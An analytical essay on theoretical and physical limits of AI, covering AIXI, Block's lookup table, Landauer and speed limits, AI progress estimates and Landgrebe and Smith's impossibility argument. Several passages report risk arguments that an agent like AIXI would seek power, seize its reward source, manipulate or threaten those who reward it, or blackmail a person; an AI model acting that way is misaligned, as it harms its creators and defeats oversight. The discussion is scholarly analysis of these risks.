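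AIXI is still a well-defined mathematical function, even though no computer can run it. Similarly, every program either halts or runs forever, even though no program can determine which for all of them. AIXI is therefore logically possible, but a computer that runs it is not. If Fox is right that no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine, then the laws of nature also rule out any other physical system that runs AIXI.

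Some uncomputable functions are further from being computable than others. A function is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can guess that another program runs forever, start running it, and change the guess if it stops. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should also be limit computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical research. Hutter called AIXI asymptotically computable in 2003, but he and Leike later showed that AIXI with an unlimited time horizon is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of the language in which the programs are written.

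The original version of AIXI is not limit computable, for two reasons. First, ties between actions cause trouble because it is harder to establish that two actions are exactly equal in value than to find the better of two unequal ones. Second, the original formula for an unlimited future counts only rewards in futures that never end. An agent using it would choose a hundredth of a point followed by an endless future with no further reward over one point followed by the end of the world. If the formula counts all rewards, and the agent may take any action within a small margin of the best, the result is limit computable, though still not computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds another limit-computable agent, whose average shortfall from the best possible play approaches zero over time.

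### AIXItl and the size of the universe

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. On each turn, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

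Hutter proves that by this measure AIXItl does at least as well as any program within those limits that has such a proof. If a program within the limits outperforms humans and has such a proof, AIXItl will also outperform them. The theorem doesn't show that such a program exists.

AIXItl's running time on every turn is proportional to t · 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. According to Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began. Even if each program needed only one step, AIXItl would need some 10^181 times that many operations to choose one action. The initial search through proofs would take even more, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

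Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, estimates that the most complex pattern the universe could have found by blind search is about 400 bits, or fifty characters. A learner that starts with no prior knowledge and does not build on what it has already learned might miss anything more complex. This severely limits blind search, which practical learning systems don't use.

### A reply to every conversation

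Block imagined a machine whose programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, with one side replying as, say, Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. Each time the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and picks again, until the hour is up. Block judges that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies make sense whatever the person types.

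A conversation of 500 words drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 can take 20,000^500 forms, or about 10^2150. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can hold about 10^90 bits of information, or 10^120 if gravitation is included. There are already more than 10^90 possible strings of 21 words. Most of the 10^2150 strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 10^500 conversations would remain, which is still too many to store.

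Block put the number at 10^1500 and suggested two ways to reduce it. The conversations could be arranged as a tree with a single stored reply to each thing the person might type, so that the tree branches only on what the person types. The conversations could also be limited to Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words. With both changes, the tree still has about 10^732 branches if the person types 250 words. Block admitted that such methods only postpone the combinatorial explosion. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit into a volume the size of a head, but this is incompatible with Lloyd's figures.

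Block's main answer was that the table's size doesn't matter for his purpose. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. A definition is supposed to hold in every logically possible case, so one counterexample refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine described. That seems right, provided the machine really is unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner workings.

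A lookup table could also choose actions other than conversational replies. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time, and a table could store an action for each sequence. If every entry held the best possible action for its situation, then until its entries ran out, the table would do everything a superintelligent agent with the same senses could do. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but this doesn't make the design contradictory.

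### What the examples prove

The table therefore shows that superhuman behaviour over a finite lifetime is neither contradictory nor uncomputable. Any finite list of inputs and outputs is computable, because a program can simply contain the list. Scott Aaronson makes this point about human conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He allows a generous 10^20 bits for everything two people might exchange before one of them is convinced that the other is conscious. The table of replies would be absurdly large but finite, so any argument that no computer could pass as human has to rest on something other than computability.

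Aaronson was responding to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computers cannot match human mathematicians. Aaronson suggests that Penrose would do better to claim that every program that passes the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that the giant table is essentially the best anyone can do. If that were true, such programs would be too large for our universe. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for the claim in 2011, and language models have since made it much less plausible. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 10^13 bits, and such models hold sensible conversations far longer than 500 words. Aaronson also reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that a compact program might exist but take exponential resources to find. In that case the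 laws of nature would allow the program, but no human team could ever write it.

The table's size also limits what it can show about minds. A common reply to such thought experiments is that a giant table would understand nothing, but a program small enough to exist could not work by looking up whole conversations. With so little memory, it would need something like concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but declines to say whether compactness determines whether something has a mind. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is more dismissive of the table, arguing that it merely swaps computation for memory and has little bearing on the philosophy of mind. On either view, someone who argues that a language model understands nothing because Block's table understands nothing is applying a claim about one kind of machine to a different kind.

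AIXI answers a different objection, that nobody can state what a fully general intelligence would be. Majumdar demands a stated distribution over tasks, and AIXI's weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) supply one over all computable environments. The weights still depend on the programming language, which can affect how the agent behaves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights that makes the agent nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine will bring zero reward for ever. An AIXI with that prior may follow a useless routine and never find out that this belief is false.

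Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the agent's first action leads permanently to heaven or to hell, and the action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other. No agent that starts without knowing which world it is in can be sure of doing well. AIXI is "optimal" in the weaker sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

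### From the ideal to agents that run

An ideal that nobody can build may still have useful approximations. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, and the results are nearly right for smooth ice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, uses universal AI in a similar way, as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The analogy holds only if agents behave more like AIXI as they come closer to it, which depends on the behaviour in question.

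Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, built the first practical agent based on AIXI. They replaced AIXI's two impossible steps with approximations a computer can run. The agent predicts by averaging over a restricted family of models, each of which predicts the next bit of input from a limited stretch of recent history. Larger models get less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI. The agent plans by sampling possible futures at random, with more samples spent on the promising ones. The full paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), included tests on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. The same agent learned each game from experience, without being given the rules.

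Veness and colleagues say that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved" in a practical agent. That is fair if it means that one method can learn many small games, but the practical agent still loses much of AIXI's generality. For example, a short program can generate a world that gives a point on every prime-numbered turn, so AIXI gives that program a high weight from the start. The practical agent's models use only a fixed number of recent turns and cannot count turns without limit. None of them contains the rule, so the agent cannot learn it however long it plays.

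In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee proposed a successor to AIXI called AIQI, which does not model its environment. It predicts the reward that will follow each available action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. AIXI has no such guarantee, because for any margin below a quarter of the maximum reward, there is an environment where AIXI fails to stay within that margin. The same is true of every deterministic agent, so AIQI's advantage comes partly from its random actions.

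However, the theorem has the demanding condition that the predictors AIQI considers must include the correct one, and which one is correct depends on how AIQI itself behaves. Kim and Lee can meet this condition with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. No ordinary computer can implement one. They also tested a computable approximation, but the guarantee applies to it only if its own predictors meet the condition. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound how many turns the agent needs.

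AIXI and its approximations differ sharply in their ability to break codes. Hutter points out that AIXI could easily read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used code whose security rests on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. The public key and the encrypted message together determine the original message, and AIXI has unlimited computation with which to find it. For an agent with limited computation, the difficulty lies in finding the factors. AIXI's ability to read encrypted messages at once therefore does not imply that sufficiently general real systems could do the same.

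*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats an argument that AIXI would seek power, even if this harmed its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give it. The argument doesn't depend on unlimited computation, so it may also apply to agents that could be built. AIXI weighs every possible plan, including plans to take control of whatever delivers the reward. An agent that can consider only some plans may never consider those, but the argument would still apply if the agent maximised expected reward, thought of such a plan and expected it to yield more reward. Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, and added that this had nothing specifically to do with AIXI.

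A system's general ability is not enough to show whether it meets those conditions. Hutter's scale of intelligence ranks agents by expected reward across all computable environments. Once the language and the time horizon are fixed, the rule at the top of the scale determines what the agent does, apart from ties. Lower-ranked agents with the same average reward can behave quite differently in any particular situation. One might earn its reward by seizing control of the source of the reward, another by doing the work.

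## How far physical law limits a thinking machine

AIXItl and Block's lookup table would need more operations or more storage than the universe can supply. Methods that need less computation and storage avoid that problem, but any thinking machine is still a physical object that uses energy, takes up space and must send signals between its parts, and physical laws limit all three.

### Energy, speed and size

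In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that this minimum exists because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever its value was before, information about the old value must therefore survive, either elsewhere in the computer's memory or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

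The same reasoning applies to any step that merges states. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), a step from n equally likely states to m equally likely ones must release at least kT ln(n/m) of heat. Erasing a bit is the case where n is 2 and m is 1. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. Cooling a computer lowers the minimum, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

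Another law limits a computer's speed according to its energy. A computer normally carries out an operation by moving between two states that a measurement could reliably tell apart. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that an isolated system needs at least h/4E to move from one such state to another, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. For a long series of such states, the minimum is h/2E per step, so each joule allows at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. The computer must hold this energy but need not use it up. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the limit on their combined speed, because each processor becomes slower in proportion.

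Hans Bremermann proposed a physical limit on computing speed in 1962. He treated the whole mass M of a computer as energy, using E = Mc², and arrived at a limit of Mc²/h. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, gives this as about 10^47 bits per second per gram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the quantum relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives a similar figure on sounder grounds, and Lloyd's own limit, 4Mc²/h, is four times Bremermann's.

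For one kilogram, this comes to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" of that mass filling one litre, and calculates from the number of states it could be in that it could store about 10^31 bits. To reach these figures, all its matter would have to turn into radiation at about 600 million degrees. Even with one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. If the kilogram stays ordinary matter and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate falls to about 10^40 operations per second, which is still 10^30 times the speed of a computer in 2000, when he was writing.

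The figure of 10^120 operations for the universe, used earlier to rule out AIXItl, comes from the same theorem. Lloyd took the energy of all the matter within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang, multiplied it by the age of the universe and divided by Planck's constant. The result counts only operations up to the present, and it grows with the square of the universe's age.

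Gravity limits how tightly anyone can pack a computer. A kilogram squeezed into a radius of about 1.5 × 10^-27 metres becomes a black hole. By Lloyd's calculation it could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but on only about 4 × 10^16 bits, and it would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, doubt that anyone could program one, partly because it would have no room for the errors it made. Gravity also limits the speed of a processor that works one step at a time. A heavier processor has more energy and so a shorter minimum step, but it must also be larger to avoid collapse, so signals take longer to cross it. Gorelik finds that the two effects balance at about 10^-43 seconds per step, whatever the mass.

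No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 42 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second and cross a brain in a millisecond or two, though many fibres are much slower. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds. A mind the size of the Earth could therefore send a message across itself and get a reply in about that time. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in a microsecond.

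Adding processors does not remove this delay. In t steps, a signal can reach only a region whose volume grows as t³, so the processors in that region can together perform at most about t⁴ operations. Ignoring constant factors, a task of 10^12 operations needs at least 1,000 steps, however many processors share it. Markov, who takes this result from a 1988 paper by Fisher, considers it one of the few reasonably tight limits. He calls the limits on energy and power very loose.

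### How much room is left

At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, converts this into a limit on arithmetic operations. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought's figure for chips at the time was about 10^13 operations per joule, about three million times below the limit.

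Most of that factor comes from the transistors. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per logical operation, about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. The remaining factor of about 100 arises because one arithmetic operation on a real chip uses as much energy as a thousand of these logical operations, whereas on Forethought's ideal chip it requires only ten erasures.

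Two estimates of the brain's energy efficiency place it above the chips but below the limit by a factor of at least 30,000. Takahashi puts the brain at 10^16 calculations per second on about 10 watts, or 10^15 per joule. Forethought assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 operations, which over thirty years is about 10^15 per second. At 20 watts, the power Reilly and Lloyd give, that is 5 × 10^13 per joule. Such estimates vary because neurons don't do arithmetic, and nobody knows how much arithmetic it would take to replace them. Reilly and Lloyd get a 10^5-fold efficiency gap between brains and AI by comparing the megawatts used to train a language model with the power of one brain. A trained model can serve millions of people, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much energy each operation needs.

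Forethought extends the calculation from chips to AI progress as a whole. It measures progress in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for how well the software uses it) and estimates how many powers of ten remain.

| Source of growth | Powers of ten left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | A projected size for GPT-6, an estimate for human learning, and a guess at how far software could surpass brains |
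| Chip technology | about 6 | Landauer's limit and ten erasures per operation |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | about 5 | A hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity and a 3,000-fold rise in energy capture |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 14 | The previous row and a further billionfold rise in energy capture |

The sum is about 23 powers of ten with the Earth's energy and 32 with the Sun's. Landauer's constant and the Sun's output come from physics, but the number of erasures per operation and AI's future share of electricity are judgements. The 3,000-fold rise involves both physics and judgement, since it would mean capturing about a third of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and people might not give up that much. Forethought sets such human constraints aside and adds that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit.

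The estimate for software is almost entirely judgement. Forethought supposed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, and so would take 10^29 operations to train. That is 10^5 times its figure for a human lifetime, so software that learned as efficiently as a person would gain five powers of ten in efficiency. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten, for a total of nine to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

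OpenAI had released models named GPT-6 by late 2026, but the figure of 10^29 operations was extrapolated from older models, not measured on these. At 10^13 operations per joule, a training run of that size would take the full output of a one-gigawatt power station for nearly four months, with every chip running at full speed throughout. If GPT-6 took 10^27 operations instead, the same reasoning would leave about 10 powers of ten for software. The estimate for chips is less sensitive, because a tenfold improvement in efficiency since 2025 would use up only one of its six powers of ten.

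### What physics removes from the extreme scenarios

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts argues that extreme scenarios about AI rest on what is logically possible, and that physics rules many of them out. Roberts is a physicist and AI researcher, but the essay's publisher, Sequoia Capital, invests in AI companies, so it is best read as the position of an interested party. People worried about AI, he writes, imagine a system with unbounded computation and then treat it as a god that can do anything logic allows. But AI runs on physical chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and if anyone kept adding GPUs, the pile would collapse into a black hole at roughly 10^37 of them. He concludes that AI systems cannot go on designing better AI systems forever.

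This is correct, and it refutes anyone who predicts infinite growth, but the limit is very high. For servers of the size and weight Roberts assumes, the collapse comes at about 3 × 10^38 kilograms, more than a hundred million times the mass of the Sun. Turning the whole Earth into such servers would supply fewer than 10^24 GPUs. Roberts asks whether any power on his list of godlike abilities is possible with 10^37 GPUs but not with 10^36, and he doesn't name one. He also grants that the limits probably don't matter to someone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

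Arguments about AI risk usually need only a system that can outdo humanity, and a large finite system might be able to. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that no future hardware will overcome certain strict limits on computation, but he still worries about superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that physical law allows human-level thought on very little power. One gigawatt would run 50 million machines that each used as much power as a brain.

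Two of the scenarios Roberts mentions are definite enough to check. In one, an AI blackmails a person by running a billion simulations of them. Roberts says he doesn't know whether physics permits this and suggests doing the calculation. At Takahashi's 10^16 calculations per second for each brain, a billion simulations would need 10^25 calculations per second. On 2025 chips, that would take 10^12 watts, roughly a third of the world's electricity. At Forethought's limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, it would take about 330 kilowatts, so energy doesn't rule the scenario out. It might still fail because nobody can read enough detail from a living brain, or because 10^16 calculations per second are too few to reproduce a person.

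The other comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who asked readers to picture an alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds". Here the speed of light does limit how large each mind could be. A signal crosses a brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, and in a millionth of that time light travels 45 centimetres. A mind that thought a million times faster than ours, and sent messages across its whole width as often per thought, could therefore be no more than about half a metre wide. If it were only as efficient as a brain, it would also give off 10 to 20 megawatts of heat, which in so small a space is a power density like that of a nuclear reactor's core. Such a mind would have to be compact and preferably much more efficient than a brain, and no known law forbids either. A civilisation of these minds could spread out, but its members would have to wait for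 one another's replies.

Physics rules out exhaustive search of the kind AIXItl relies on. Gorelik recounts Bremermann's example of a computer with the mass of the Earth, which would process 10^75 bits per second and still be far too slow to run through every possible game of chess. Chess programs beat every human player without searching every game.

Takahashi makes a better case that physical limits matter, because he applies them to a particular step in the risk argument. Some scenarios end with a "singleton", a single agent that can effectively counter anything its opponents might do. To stay in that position, the agent has to predict its rivals and its surroundings faster than they can act. The computation needed for such predictions often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so each doubling of computing power extends them only slightly. Distant copies of the agent also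 can't agree on a response faster than light can travel between them. A small lead in intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee dominance. This seems right where the rivals have similar resources. It is less reassuring for people, whose resources might be much smaller, and Takahashi accepts that an agent with a lucky temporary lead could make it permanent before the others caught up.

### Limits that depend on their conditions

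Several of these limits are also weaker than they look. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must dissipate a minimum of energy. Landauer found that only logically irreversible operations must. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) defines these as operations whose output does not uniquely determine their inputs. Flipping a bit is reversible, but AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, is not, because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs.

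In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps. It keeps enough information to undo each step, copies out the final answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to its starting state. Landauer's limit therefore sets no minimum on the energy a computation needs. Forethought notes that reversible chips could go beyond its six powers of ten. *A Compositional Account of Generalized Reversible Computing* (2025) describes a theory by Frank in which an operation has to be reversible only for the states in which the computer uses it, which may make the reversibility condition easier to meet.

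Some erasure is hard to avoid. Every real computer makes errors, and correcting them pushes unwanted information into the environment, releasing at least the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence itself needs irreversible steps, such as imagining future events and forgetting. This is doubtful for imagining the future, because Bennett's result applies to planning as it does to any other computation. The argument is stronger for forgetting, because a machine with a fixed memory that keeps taking in new observations must eventually erase old ones. But the energy needed for that erasure depends on how much the machine observes, not on how long it thinks about each observation.

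Reversible computing at a useful scale is nomologically possible, as far as anyone knows, but not yet technologically possible. Markov describes superconducting circuits, run at 4 kelvin, that dissipate less than Landauer's threshold, but they apparently do not scale. Ordinary chips would gain little from reversible computing, since they lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and signal-boosting repeaters. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that even plain erasure dissipates much more heat in practice than Landauer's principle requires.

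The limit on speed also has an exception. Margolus and Levitin's theorem restricts how quickly a system can reach a fully distinguishable state, and Lloyd assumed that every operation requires such a change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer that doesn't meet this assumption. Its state spreads over many stages of the calculation at once, so each operation changes the whole only slightly. It can perform any number of operations while passing through about three fully distinguishable states, and its speed per unit of energy increases with the length of the calculation. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed. A limit needs further assumptions, for instance about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts the point.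 The theorem therefore supports Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 only for computers in which every operation produces a fully distinguishable state.

Engineers have worked around a limit of this sort in chip manufacturing. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. This seemed to prevent the 193-nanometre lasers that print chips from making features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Engineers altered the masks that shape the light so that the blurring produced the pattern they wanted, and they lit the masks unevenly. Markov reports that by 2014 the same lasers were making chips of the 14-nanometre generation. The law of optics still held for a single focused spot, but the engineers' method no longer relied on one.

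The best-known case in physics is also von Neumann's, a 1932 proof that appeared to rule out "hidden variables" in quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of results. Hidden variables would be further facts that fix each result in advance, much as the motions of individual molecules fix the pressure of a gas. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the problem with the proof to one of its four premises, that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure those quantities together.

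Quantum mechanics obeys the rule that averages add up, but if hidden variables fix every result, the rule can't hold in each individual case. The average of a quantity would then simply be its value, so the values would have to add up too. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in any direction gives +1 or −1. The spin along the diagonal between two perpendicular directions is the sum of the spins along those directions, divided by √2. If the values added up, the diagonal spin would be √2, 0 or −√2, which no measurement ever gives.

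Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, objected to the premise in 1935, and John Bell did so independently in 1966. Experiments show only that the rule holds for averages over many cases, so a hidden-variable theory does not have to obey it in each individual case. David Bohm's hidden-variable theory, published in 1952, was also a working counterexample.

Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that Hermann and Bell treated von Neumann unfairly. He considers the proof valid and says von Neumann claimed only that hidden-variable theories must depart from the way quantum mechanics represents physical quantities. Mermin and Schack reply by quoting von Neumann's statement that, for any non-statistical description to be possible, quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false". That statement is too strong, since Bohm's theory reproduces the predictions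 of quantum mechanics. Both sides agree that the theorem does not exclude every hidden-variable theory, though they disagree about what von Neumann meant.

Bell then proved a better theorem, which applies the rule about sums only to quantities that an experiment can measure together. He went on to question one of its premises, that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Bohm's theory doesn't satisfy that premise either.

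## The claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence, for reasons unrelated to energy, speed or hardware. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* appeared in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Saba (2022), in a review of the same title, called the book's argument perhaps the strongest anyone had made against human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated the argument in October in *Why machines will still not rule the world* and answered two objections, one from physics and one from the test scores of recent models.

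### From complex systems to missing models

Their argument has four steps.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that past averages do not fix future behaviour.
3. A machine that learns from data is reliable only if its training data and the situations it meets later come from the same probability distribution.
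4. In a non-ergodic world they never do. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and without a model a computer has nothing to compute.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems, including parts that change over time, energy that flows in from outside, and small initial differences that can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. The 2026 paper gives most weight to non-ergodicity, one of the seven features.

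A process is ergodic if the average over a single, long enough run equals the average across all its possible runs. In symbols, (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt approaches E[X] as T grows, where X(t) is the measured quantity at time t and E[X] is its average across all runs. In a bottle of still water at an even temperature, each molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so tracking one molecule gives the same picture as a snapshot of them all, until the bottle is heated or shaken.

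Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will have about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, average wealth should be about $13,150, while the typical player should have 52 cents. Only about one player in seven makes a profit, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

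The argument is linked to AI by how learning systems train, which is by adjusting themselves until their average error on the training examples is small. This average is a good estimate of their later error only if the later examples come from the same distribution. If people and their surroundings keep changing, good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

That is correct, and engineers who deploy AI systems worry about it constantly, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove that learning will fail. Non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn. Someone who watches a few hundred rounds of the gamble can work out both multipliers and the odds, and then predict that the average will rise while most players go broke. Or suppose a person picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and tosses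 it for ever. The average across both possibilities is 50 per cent heads, but no single run settles there, so the process is non-ergodic. After twenty tosses, an observer will almost certainly know which coin it is.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack its recurring patterns. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that human life has too few recurring patterns for any model to capture what matters. This is a claim about the world, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish. They also grant that language models contain partial models that produce mostly correct syntax, though they say some fundamental principles of syntax are missing. Language models can therefore learn at least some of the patterns.

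### The argument from the brain

The most common objection is that brains already do what the argument says no machine can do. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. A brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate a brain, and nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing whatever a brain does.

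Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. One is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that physics's models of nature are incomplete. This is fair, but it shows only that the principle might be false. Human-level AI is impossible only if the principle is false of brains in particular, but Fox argues that no current physical theory gives any system powers beyond those of a Turing machine.

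They also reply that a simulation needs equations describing the brain and its exact starting state. A brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has those equations or could measure that state. This reply is much better because it holds even if Deutsch was right, and it does rule out copying a particular brain particle by particle with any currently foreseeable method.

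Landgrebe and Smith's remaining reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict what an open environment will do next. But human brains don't predict that either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. An exact simulation with working senses and limbs would respond as the original person would, so it would be intelligent by that definition.

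A weaker argument from the brain does not rely on any principle about computers. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, who believe that intelligence is entirely physical. They therefore have to accept that the laws of nature allow a physical system with human-level intelligence, because humans are such systems. The remaining dispute is whether people can make one that runs on a computer.

Some defenders of AI appeal instead to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as anyone likes over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the theorems don't establish whether training will find the right network. They also doubt that human behaviour is a stable function, since it depends on a shifting context. Block's lookup table answers this doubt for any finite stretch of behaviour,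 because its entries can depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Which kind of impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can come to know a complex system's dynamics. In their reply about the brain's equations, they write that they do not claim these dynamics are "uncomputable once known". This concession largely determines what they can mean by "mathematically impossible".

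If the dynamics of a brain are computable, then a program that reproduces them exists as a mathematical object, just as AIXItl does. Its description contains no contradiction, so it is logically possible. Landgrebe and Smith do not argue that a law of nature forbids a computer from running it, either. People lack the knowledge to write it, which Record would call a missing conceptual means. The claim is therefore about technological possibility, and it covers every human group that will ever exist, not just present-day laboratories. Landgrebe and Smith describe it at one point as the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models".

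Landgrebe and Smith describe the impossibility differently in several passages of their book, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). In one, they say that by mathematical impossibility they primarily mean that a solution cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and they give the halting problem as an example. That would make human-level AI logically impossible. In another, they compare it to a perpetual motion machine, which is logically possible but breaks the laws of thermodynamics. Over the years they have described the same conclusion in terms that fit all three grades of possibility, but their evidence bears only on the narrowest, technological possibility.

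Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, makes a similar criticism. He says that showing something is logically impossible requires a reductio proof like the one for the halting problem, and that the book has none. Landgrebe and Smith argue that "any known type" of mathematical model fails for complex systems, but unknown types might still work. They even say that mathematicians will discover new kinds of models, though not the kind that AI would need. Rapaport calls the claim they do support "epistemic", but it concerns what people have the methods to do, so it is a claim about technological possibility.

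He also notes that the book nearly defines complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. That definition makes it trivially true that complex systems resist modelling, and the hard part is showing that the brain is one of them. The textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite for this point rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as algorithmic.

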